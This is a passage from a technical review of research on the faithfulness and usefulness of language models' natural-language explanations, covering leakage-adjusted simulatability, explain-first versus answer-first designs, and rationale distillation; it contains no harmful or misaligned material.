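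Leakage isn't necessarily a fault, because a good reason for an answer will usually indicate which answer it supports. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI. They therefore kept the leaking explanations and scored them separately from the others.

For each item, the simulator makes three predictions of the model's output. Write:

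- a = 1 if it is right when it has the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise;
- b = 1 if it is right when it has only the input, and 0 otherwise;
- k = 1 if it is right when it has only the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

An item counts as leaking if k = 1. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is then:

- LAS₁ = the average of (a − b) over the leaking items
- LAS₀ = the average of (a − b) over the non-leaking items
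- LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Subtracting b from a removes credit for outputs that were predictable without the explanation. The quality score of Wiegreffe and colleagues uses a similar subtraction but counts correct labels, whereas LAS counts matches with the model's own output. LAS gives the two groups equal weight so that the leaking items, which are usually far more numerous, do not dominate the result.

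Take ten items, of which eight leak:

| | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | +0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 7 | +0.10 |

Over all ten items, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 80%. But LAS is (0.25 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.125, because it averages the gain of 0.25 on items where the explanation gives the label away with the loss of 0.50 on items where it doesn't.

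The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since the two non-leaking items count as much as the other eight. If the simulator with the explanation had been right about just one of those two, LAS would have been +0.125. The real data can have a similar imbalance. If 97% of explanations leak, about 300 of the 9,824 test pairs in e-SNLI determine half of the score.

The non-leaking group contains every explanation from which the simulator guessed wrongly, so it includes both subtle explanations that make sense only with the question and bad ones that point to a different answer. One CommonsenseQA item asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human explanation reads only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The simulator was right without this explanation and wrong with it, so the item scored −1.

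### The scores

Hase and colleagues report LAS multiplied by 100, so that it reads as percentage points. The figures after ± give the 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanations | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Multi-task reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Multi-task rationalizing | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Serial reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
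| Serial rationalizing | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

Explanations written for a label score higher than those written from the input alone, in both the serial and multi-task designs and on both datasets. The intervals overlap in only one of the four comparisons, the multi-task one on CommonsenseQA. Retraining with two more random seeds changed the sizes of the differences but never their direction. The most extreme figure in the table, −15.83, seems to be partly due to chance, since the other two seeds gave −5.55 and −4.66.

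The scores depend more heavily on the choice of model. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa for the serial designs on SNLI, rationalizing still scored higher than reasoning, at 4.74 against −0.44, but with an interval of ±9.68. The score for human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09. So the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the claim that some systems explain about as well as people is much less secure.

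Hase and colleagues also checked whether a T5 simulator is a reasonable substitute for a person. Three of them took the simulator's role on 600 items, using human explanations and those from serial rationalizing. They agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 items (a rank correlation of 0.53), but agreement on the scores of individual items was weaker (a correlation of 0.29). The explanation corrected T5's wrong guess on 159 items but did the same for the human simulator on only 50 of those, often because the person could already predict the output from the input alone. LAS therefore reflects what helps T5, which only partly matches what helps a person.

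In a separate test, crowd workers rated explanations from one to five for how well they explained the answer. Their ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. A comparison of the two orders based on such ratings may therefore largely measure how clearly each explanation reveals its answer.

### Why explanations written for a label score higher

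In multi-task reasoning, the model produces its label and its explanation in separate passes, so the two can disagree. It might label the truck pair "neutral" and then explain why leaning over a truck involves touching it. A simulator that relies on the explanation will predict "entailment" and be wrong. Such an item is also in the non-leaking group, where each item carries extra weight. Hase and colleagues traced this design's low scores to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator.

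Conditioning on the label largely prevents this, because a model given the label can produce a reason for that label. On SNLI, the simulator given the explanation predicted the model's output 99.97% of the time with multi-task rationalizing and 93.72% of the time with multi-task reasoning.

Explanations from serial reasoning, by contrast, tended to leak the label on items where the output was already easy to guess from the input, so they added little.

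Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, found a similar difficulty in relation extraction and sentiment classification, where explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading. They trained their explanation generator with the label as an input. At test time, before a label had been predicted, their classifier used explanations retrieved from similar sentences. The system generated a new explanation afterwards, using the predicted label.

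Most of the LAS evidence does not compare explain-then-predict with predict-then-explain, so the results do not clearly favor predict-then-explain. The explanation can influence the label in both serial designs but in neither multi-task design. Switching from reasoning to rationalizing changes what the explanation depends on, but not whether it can influence the label.

Serial reasoning (explain-then-predict) and multi-task rationalizing (predict-then-explain) are the pair that matches the two orders, but they also differ in the number of networks and the training procedure. Which one scores higher depends on the dataset. On SNLI, predict-then-explain scores higher, 4.34 against 0.55, though the intervals overlap. On CommonsenseQA, explain-then-predict scores higher in the main run, 3.76 against −1.31, but lower with one of the other two seeds.

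Multi-task rationalizing also shows most clearly that LAS does not measure whether explanations influence a model's output. Its explanations have no such influence, yet they score as well as human ones on SNLI, and they make its output almost perfectly predictable. The simulator can recover the label from the explanation because the explanation was generated with that label as input.

The adjustment for leakage doesn't remove this problem, because it only separates out explanations that reveal the label by themselves. LAS still rewards explanations that reveal the label in combination with the input.

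Hase and colleagues also tried to improve LAS by training the explanations directly. They rewarded the two multi-task models for explanations that helped the simulator and penalised explanations that leaked, without rewarding the models for labels that the simulator could guess. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the leakage of multi-task rationalizing from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised its LAS from −1.31 to 3.08, although the increase in LAS was not statistically significant. Such training can't make the label depend on the explanation in a design that has no path from the explanation to the label. Testing whether an explanation affects a label requires an intervention such as NILE's swap, and LAS doesn't include one.

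### Predicting answers to other questions

Later researchers dealt with leakage by asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. Knowing the first answer doesn't reveal the second, so an explanation that only restates the first answer no longer helps the observer much.

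Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both orders, on yes-or-no questions that need several facts and on choosing the better of two replies to a user. Explaining first had no substantial advantage, although they had expected it to do better because the model would have the explanation available when it answered.

They also made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, much as NILE's generators do for two of the three labels. In 83.4% of cases, the model's answers to related questions matched what its normal explanations implied, compared with only 38.2% for the forced explanations. Both kinds of explanation came after the answer, so the difference came from which answer the model had to defend.

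Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found little difference between the two orders with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. They measured how much an explanation improved a judge's predictions of the model's answers to altered questions. With a weaker language model as judge, chains of thought written before the answer raised accuracy by 30.2 points, and explanations written afterwards raised it by 31.5. With a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. For 28 human participants, who saw explanations of both kinds from GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five. Hong and Roth state that explanations can help with prediction without being faithful.

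The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, covers 18 models tested in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. Five other language models then predict what it will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the questions come from real records in medicine, business and the census, and the rest are dilemmas about self-driving cars.

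The study reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

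Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve.

The models were randomly prompted to give either the answer or the explanation first, and the published gains combine both orders. The gains are evidence that explanations are informative, but they can't be used to compare the orders. A side experiment with the Qwen 3 models comes closer to a comparison. The explanations in the replies were more useful to the predictors than the full chains of thought, even though the latter come before the answer. The chains were over five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

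The same study also replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, and in the other four families the borrowed explanations kept between 91% and 95% of the gain. A borrowed explanation can't have influenced the original answer, because a different model wrote it. Most of the predictive value therefore doesn't depend on the explanation having helped produce the answer.

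The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, but it appeared in all five families. The researchers attribute it to a model's privileged knowledge of itself. That knowledge could inform the explanation whether it comes before or after the answer, since both can share a source inside the model.

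## Training the same model in both orders: accuracy, data and distillation

The early comparisons of the two orders also varied the networks' size or training. Jang and Lukasiewicz kept more of this constant. They built every system from T5-base (220 million parameters), used the same training settings, and averaged results over three training runs. Their predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict systems each use two T5 models. In the explain-then-predict system, the model that predicts the label takes both the input and the explanation. A third, joint system uses one T5 model for both tasks and generates the label before the explanation, like the earlier WT5 system.

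They also varied how many training examples had a human explanation, though every example had a label. The figures are percentage accuracies on the e-SNLI test set and the CoS-E validation set.

| | e-SNLI, 10% explained | e-SNLI, all explained | CoS-E, 3 options, all explained | CoS-E, 5 options, all explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 87.65 | 90.91 | 64.11 | 53.43 |
| Explain-then-predict | 83.87 | 89.22 | 55.96 | 46.93 |
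| Explain-then-predict, retrained on generated explanations | 90.16 | 90.34 | 65.13 | 55.94 |
| Predict-then-explain | 90.81 | 90.81 | 65.05 | 57.74 |

The predict-then-explain score on e-SNLI stays at 90.81% regardless of the number of explanations, because the label model is an ordinary T5 classifier that receives no explanations, even in training. The score is therefore also T5's accuracy without explanations. Explaining first lowers accuracy by 1.6 points when every example has an explanation and by 6.9 points when only a tenth do. On CoS-E, which has fewer than 10,000 training questions, it lowers accuracy by 9 to 11 points.

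The joint model also gives the label first, but it scores 4.3 points below the predict-then-explain system on the five-option questions. Using one network instead of two changed the score more on those questions than the order did on fully explained e-SNLI.

### Missing explanations and mismatched explanations

Jang and Lukasiewicz give two reasons for the lower accuracy of explain-then-predict. One is that it can't learn from examples without explanations, since both of its networks need them. With a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, it trains on about 55,000 pairs, while the predict-first label model trains on all 549,000. This matters when there are many labels and few explanations, but it is unrelated to how a trained model uses the text it writes.

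The other reason is that the label model is trained on human explanations but at test time gets explanations from the other network. For the man leaning over the truck, it might be trained on "leaning over a truck involves touching it" and then, on a similar pair, receive only "a man is a person". Human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always give the label away, so training does little to make the label model use the premise and hypothesis. When a generated explanation supports the wrong label, the model is likely to predict that label.

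To separate the two reasons, Jang and Lukasiewicz retrained the label model on generated explanations. When every example already has a human explanation, retraining changes only the source of the explanations. Accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 89.22% to 90.34%, closing about 70% of the gap to predict-then-explain. Retraining closed 9.0 of the 10.8 points on five-option CoS-E and the whole gap on the three-option version. So most of the loss came from the mismatch. When only a tenth of the examples have human explanations, retraining fixes both problems, because the explanation model can also generate explanations for the rest.

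Replacing good explanations with poor ones can only reduce accuracy if the label model uses the explanations, so the lost accuracy is a sign that they influence the labels. Retraining may restore accuracy partly by weakening that influence. Jang and Lukasiewicz measured only accuracy, so their results can't show whether it does.

### Relying on human explanations

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write explanations and BERT to predict labels from the input and an explanation. Besides e-SNLI, they used ECQA, a more detailed set of human explanations for the five-option CommonsenseQA questions.

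| BERT's explanations in training | At test time | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Human | Human | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Human | GPT-2 | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Human, then GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 46.0% | 86.6% |

On ECQA, the classifier trained on human explanations fell from 94.5% to 25.3% accuracy when given generated ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Further training on generated explanations raised it to 46%. That is better than the classifier without explanations, but this baseline is weak, since BERT scored 56.7% on five-option CommonsenseQA without explanations in Rajani and colleagues' 2019 work. On e-SNLI, every classifier given generated explanations did worse than the one without explanations.

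Kunz and colleagues interpret the recovery as the classifier learning to tell reliable from unreliable information. Another of their tests suggests that it also learns to use explanations less. They trained BERT on generated explanations alone and then gave it human ones. Accuracy rose only from 40.6% to 52.2%, while a classifier trained on human explanations reached 94.5%. When the generated explanations came from a second GPT-2 model, which had also learned to predict labels, the same switch raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 47.9%. Unfamiliarity with the human style may partly explain these small gains, but a classifier that still depended heavily on the content of explanations should have gained more from good ones.

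### When the label model reads nothing else

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a label model on human rationales alone, without the original input, and then tested it on rationales from three sources.

| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| T5 trained to write rationales only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
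| Joint T5, label first | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |

Even human rationales are often not sufficient on CoS-E, where adding the input raised accuracy by 5.58 points on the three-option version and by more on the five-option one. For example, the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" answers a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, but the label model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question.

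On the five-option questions, hiding the question lowers accuracy by 12 points even with human rationales, and replacing those with the pipeline's own rationales lowers it by another 23. The second drop reflects both the mismatch and wrong rationales, and Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

The joint model's rationales identify the correct answer more often than the pipeline's do, by almost 8 points on five-option CoS-E. Jang and Lukasiewicz found a larger difference on the same version of CoS-E when they retrained a label model on each system's explanations. The label model answered correctly 57.99% of the time with explanations from predict-then-explain and 36.15% of the time with those from explain-then-predict. But the predict-then-explain system's own answers were right 57.74% of the time, which suggests that the label model was mostly recovering the answer each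 explanation was written from, much as the simulator of Hase and colleagues did.

### Moving the rationale behind the label

People wrote the original rationales in all these systems. Researchers now more often get rationales from a large language model (the teacher) and fine-tune a much smaller one (the student) to reproduce them along with the answers, which is a form of distillation. The student usually learns to write the rationale first, as in chain of thought.

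Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested whether the rationale has to come before the label. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a rationale for each training question. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and the tasks were CommonsenseQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and QuaRel. They trained each student on labels alone, on rationales followed by labels, and on labels followed by the same rationales. They then repeated the training with the words of each rationale shuffled.

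| Task | Student | Label only | Rationale before | Rationale after | Scrambled, before | Scrambled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 |
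| | Gemma-2B | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 |

Rationales helped in both positions, but in all nine comparisons they helped more after the label. The average gain over labels alone was 5.0 points with the rationale before the label and 8.3 points with it after. Some of the differences between the two orders are tiny. On OpenbookQA, GPT-2 did half a point better with the rationale after the label, a difference of about three of the 500 test questions.

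A student that answers first can stop as soon as it has given the label, so its gain must come through the weights.

Scrambling the words in the rationales lowered the scores of students that answered first by only 1.2 points on average, so anything they learned from the rationales didn't require grammatical sentences or steps in a logical order. The scores of students that gave the rationale first fell sharply, as one would expect if they use the text they write. However, all three did worse than guessing on QuaRel, scoring below 50% on questions with two options, so some may have failed to produce a usable answer at all. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked many of the words, students that wrote the rationale first often kept producing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

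### What a student needs from a rationale

Word order hardly matters in a rationale placed after the label, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked for the words that matter most. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, to pick the 15 most important tokens in each rationale, which averaged 36 tokens. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the selected tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Putting only the selected tokens after the label worked about as well as using the full rationale. With GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, for example, accuracy was 71.30% with the selected tokens and 70.92% with the full rationale.

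Words that crowd workers picked from the QuaRel rationales raised GPT-2's accuracy from 59.05% to 67.06%, while the full rationales raised it to 71.04%. Adding fifteen words whose word vectors were similar to the label's had almost no effect. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer.

Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, using a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. They fine-tuned it on 900 examples from CinePile, a set of multiple-choice questions about film clips. Its accuracy was 30.34% before training, 36.34% after training on answers alone, and 38.34% when a short rationale followed each answer. When randomly generated, unrelated text replaced the rationales, accuracy fell to 28.00%, lower than before training, so a student's rationales have to be about the question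 even if they may not need to be in order.

Singh and colleagues also tried putting the rationale before the answer. They report that this lowered performance and biased the model towards the last option, and suggest that reasoning before answering is too demanding for a model of that size.

### Training on the justification alone

In these distillation experiments, the student trains on the correct labels as well as the rationales. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, isolated the contribution of the rationale by leaving the label out of the training objective. For an input x, an answer y and a justification made up of tokens c₁ to c_T, they minimised

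L = −Σ log P(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to T.

The model has the correct answer as context but isn't trained to produce it. Each model trained on about 3,500 maths problems, with justifications it had written after being given the answers.

Sin and colleagues gave ten open models further training and tested them on nine benchmarks, with the answer always coming first. The training improved accuracy in 73% of the 90 cases, compared with prompting the original models to answer and then justify. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, rose from 40.22% to 45.17% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though all its training problems were mathematical. Other scores fell, including Gemma-3 27B's, which dropped from 15.13% to 12.55% on AMC 12, a school mathematics competition. The comparison models had no further training, so extra practice with mathematical text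 in general could explain part of the gain.

Together with the results of Wadhwa and colleagues, this is good evidence that rationales can improve a model that never reads them before answering.

Sin and colleagues also found a gain without any training. Telling a model to answer first and then justify its answer raised accuracy in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with a plain request for the answer. Llama-3.3 70B went from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8. Because the answer comes before the justification, only the instruction could have affected it. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model told to justify its answer already computes some of the justification while producing the answer. Asking for a summary or a confidence rating instead gave somewhat lower accuracy. On GPQA the averages were 32.59% with a summary, 34.53% with a confidence rating and 35.88% with a justification.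 The margin over confidence ratings is small, so the gain may not be entirely specific to asking for a justification.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

One explanation for why rationales help more after the label than before it is that the teacher already had the correct answer when it wrote them. This was the case in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues, much as it was for the crowd workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations. A student that explains first has to imitate such a rationale without knowing the answer.

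Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, tested both orders on a medical task: predicting from a person's health history whether they will be diagnosed with dementia within five years. A language model wrote the training rationales from the history and the known outcome. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen models with the same rationale text placed either before or after the answer. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, which give the probability that a randomly chosen person who is later diagnosed gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5.

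| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

In a larger sweep over 504 configurations, models that wrote a free-form rationale first averaged 0.604, against 0.734 for models trained on labels alone. Poor rationales don't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, and Su and colleagues found that worked examples with the same kind of rationale improved predictions when used in the prompt instead of for training.

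Their explanation is a stronger version of the mismatch in Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiment. In training, the explain-first model learns to predict the true outcome y from the history x and a rationale R(x, y). Because that rationale was made from both x and y, it contains information about y that is unavailable in a real prediction. At test time, the model has to rely on a rationale it writes from x alone. A model that predicts first learns y from x, and its rationale follows a label both in training and in use. The results fit this account, but moving the rationale changes both whether the label can depend on the rationale and whether the rationale suits its position.

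*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) always puts the reasoning first and varies only whether the teacher had the answer while writing it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, students scored 16.2 points lower when the teacher had the answer. Most of the drop came from chains that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. When the teacher worked without the answer, the student scored 95.1%, practically the same as its 95.2% before training. So a large part of the apparent disadvantage of explaining first can come from rationales that were written with the answer already known. A fairer comparison of the two orders would also use rationales written without the answer, placed both before and after it.

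### Where explaining first still helps

Training on rationales can lower accuracy even when the rationales were written without knowing the answer in advance. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 tasks and kept those that led it to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale followed by the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy fell on 11 of the tasks, which ranged from sentiment analysis to natural language inference, but rose by more than 40% on all four maths tasks.

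Replacing the rationales with blank sequences of the same length removed the harm, so the harm came from the rationales' content. Zhu and colleagues also studied 100 questions that only the model with rationales got wrong. The rationale was unreasonable or off topic in 75 of them, only restated the problem in 23, and contradicted the answer in 2.

In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) favor answering first mainly because errors in the rationale then cannot affect the answer. They also argue that a student model trained this way concentrates on hard examples, because it has to produce strange rationales for its wrong answers and so incurs a larger error. This second argument is doubtful, because in their training objective the rationale follows the correct answer, whatever the student would have answered.

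They accept that answering first hurts performance on questions that need several steps. One of their examples requires working out how long it takes to read the Bible 15 times and how many Wednesdays there are in a year. A student that explains first can write down each result and use it in the next step. Their system therefore uses an added module to estimate each question's complexity and choose the order accordingly. Sin and colleagues likewise expect problems that need a long search to benefit from reasoning before the answer. Even after they trained it on justifications, Llama-3.3 70B correctly answered only 11.78% of the problems from one Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament.

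Training a model to explain first can also make it less committed to an answer before it starts reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tests this on medical multiple-choice questions by making a model answer before it writes any reasoning and again after each step. Before distillation, the model started with an average probability of 0.75 on its eventual answer. After distillation, this fell to 0.64, and the answer became stable slightly later in the reasoning. The distilled model isn't simply choosing an option and then writing reasoning to fit it, although 0.64 is still well above the 0.25 that an even split over four options would give.

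## Two tests of whether labels and rationales are associated inside a model

A network that learns to label and explain may learn the two as separate skills. For the man leaning over the truck, a model might answer "entailment" because both sentences mention a truck, then write that leaning over a truck involves touching it because human explanations of entailments often take that form. The label and the rationale would both be correct, but the rationale would not describe how the model reached the label.

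Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know whether joint models keep the two skills apart in this way. They couldn't compare a rationale with the model's real reasons, because nobody knows what those are, so they looked for two indirect signs of a connection, which they call robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement. In the first, labels and rationales break down at the same level of noise in the input. In the second, both depend on the same input words.

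### WT5, the model behind the tests

Their joint model is a small version of WT5 (short for "Why, T5?"), which Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) introduced in *WT5?!*. WT5 is an ordinary T5 model with a different training format. When the input starts with "explain", the model writes a label, then "explanation:", then a reason. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain", the model writes only the label.

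Crowd workers accepted 90% of the e-SNLI explanations written by the largest WT5 model (11 billion parameters), compared with 78% of those written by humans. When trained on only 100 CoS-E explanations, the model wrote explanations about as good as when it was trained on all of them. It could also explain some CoS-E answers after seeing explanations only for e-SNLI. Because this skill transfers so easily, it may have little to do with how the model solves either task.

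Narang and colleagues didn't claim that the explanations were faithful. They conceded that "the model could potentially just make up" a reason that sounds sensible, as people do.

Learning to explain did affect the labels that Wiegreffe and colleagues' models predicted. On three-option CoS-E, the joint model was 4.3 points less accurate than a T5 model trained on labels alone. It was 6.1 points less accurate on the five-option version and practically as accurate on e-SNLI. But the drops on CoS-E could just mean that the two tasks compete for the same weights.

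### Robustness equivalence

T5 represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to every embedding when they tested the trained model, but not during training. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and increased σ² in steps.

If the label and the rationale both survive a given level of noise, or both fail, they count this as a sign of association. If only one survives, they conclude that the mechanisms producing the two can't be strongly associated.

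For labels, they counted how many changed and how many were still correct. For rationales, they used a quality score:

rationale quality = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

Both accuracies come from separate T5 models that predict the correct label. LAS uses the joint model's own label instead, but Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this because the joint model often gives no usable label under heavy noise.

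Human rationales score 21.26 on three-option CoS-E, while the joint model's rationales score −6.21 even before noise is added. By this measure, the model's rationales were already more harmful than helpful.

The question about eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", shows what the noise does:

| Noise variance | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | have fun | the only thing people are trying to do is have fun |
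| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | as at 0, with "while eating a hamburger with friends" added |
| 20 | a garbled piece of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | none | a sentence fragment and a run of quotation marks |
| 30 | none | "a indigestion", over and over |
| 35 | none | "a" and a run of punctuation marks |

The results for the whole three-option dataset follow the same pattern. Label accuracy falls most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the rationale score reaches its minimum at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that both outputs are stable up to 15 and unstable from 20 upward. They reach similar conclusions for five-option CoS-E and e-SNLI.

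Above a variance of 20, the score rises again even though the rationales keep getting worse. At 30, the rationale repeats "indigestion", which points to a wrong option and may mislead the model that reads it. At 35, the rationale no longer contains anything misleading, so the model probably ignores it and relies on the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat all rationales at variances above 20 as unstable.

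The shared threshold is weaker evidence of an association than it seems. Under heavy noise the model often fails to write "explanation:", so it is unclear where the label ends. Wiegreffe and colleagues mark the label as wrong in these cases, which is why accuracy falls to zero rather than to chance. The noise is therefore partly disrupting the model's ability to write in the trained format, and that would affect any two outputs from the same decoder. A network trained to label a sentence pair and then translate the premise into German might well fail at both tasks at noise levels between 15 and 20, even though the translation does not explain the label.

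A good control would have been to add the same noise to two separate T5 models, one writing only labels and the other only rationales. If those also failed between 15 and 20, the shared threshold would not be evidence of a connection inside the joint model. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained both kinds of model for other comparisons, but report the noise test only for the joint model.

Two of their other examples show what the test can miss. In one, the model answers "stress" and explains that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which does not support that answer. Yet the label and rationale stay much the same up to a variance of 15 and collapse at 20, as in the hamburger example. In the other, the model first says that someone would install air conditioning in a house, because a house is the only place that would have it. At a variance of 20, it switches to "movie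 theatre" and explains that this "is the only option that is not a movie". The rationale has changed along with the label, but a label-first model can produce that change simply by conditioning on the label it has already generated.

Later researchers criticised the method too. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that Wiegreffe and colleagues defined their similarity thresholds loosely and did not justify their design choices well. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, show that this type of noise can stop a model from understanding the task. They had a small Gemma 2 model judge whether a statement makes sense. The model correctly switched its answer when they replaced a few words to make an illogical statement logical. When they added noise, it gave both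 answers similar probabilities.

### Feature importance agreement

The second sign concerns particular input words. Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated a word's importance from a gradient, which measures how much the model's score for an output token changes when an input embedding changes very slightly. They added up the absolute values in each gradient (its L1 norm) and summed over the output tokens. Since the label and the rationale occupy different positions in the output, the importance of input token i splits into two parts:

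aᵢ = Σ ‖∇ᵢ lₖ‖₁ over the label tokens k + Σ ‖∇ᵢ lₖ‖₁ over the rationale tokens k

Here lₖ is the model's raw score for output token k, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of input token i. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Rank the tokens of each input by their importance for the rationale.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them in both the training and test data.
3. Retrain the joint model on the masked data and measure its label accuracy.
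4. Compare this with a model retrained after masking the same share of tokens at random.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, masking the tokens most important for the label and measuring rationale quality. They would have counted a clear difference from random masking in either direction as agreement.

They found an association between labels and rationales in both directions on all three datasets. Masking the tokens that mattered for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens that mattered for the label. Masking the tokens that mattered for the label also damaged the rationales more than random masking did.

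However, random masking is an easy baseline to beat. It often removes words like "a" and "in", while the gradients presumably pick out words like "leans", "touching" and "truck". Removing those words would hurt a model's performance on almost any task involving the sentences, including translation. Masking random nouns and verbs would have been a harder comparison.

The effect of masking label-important tokens on rationale quality is also hard to interpret. Without these tokens, the model gives more wrong labels, which also lower the quality score, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The noise test has the same problem, so in both tests the rationale results partly repeat the label results. Label accuracy after masking rationale-important tokens is the cleaner measurement because it doesn't use the quality score.

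Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Robustness equivalence may not even be necessary, because a sentence can go wrong in more ways than a one-word label. A faithful rationale could become unreadable while the label was still correct.

They are right that the properties are not sufficient. Two mechanisms that receive the same input can respond to the same words and fail under the same noise without sharing anything else. The model writes its label first, so neither test could show that the rationale's text affected the label. At best, passing the tests supports explanatory faithfulness by suggesting that some of the same information went into both outputs.

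### FRAME: testing the quality score

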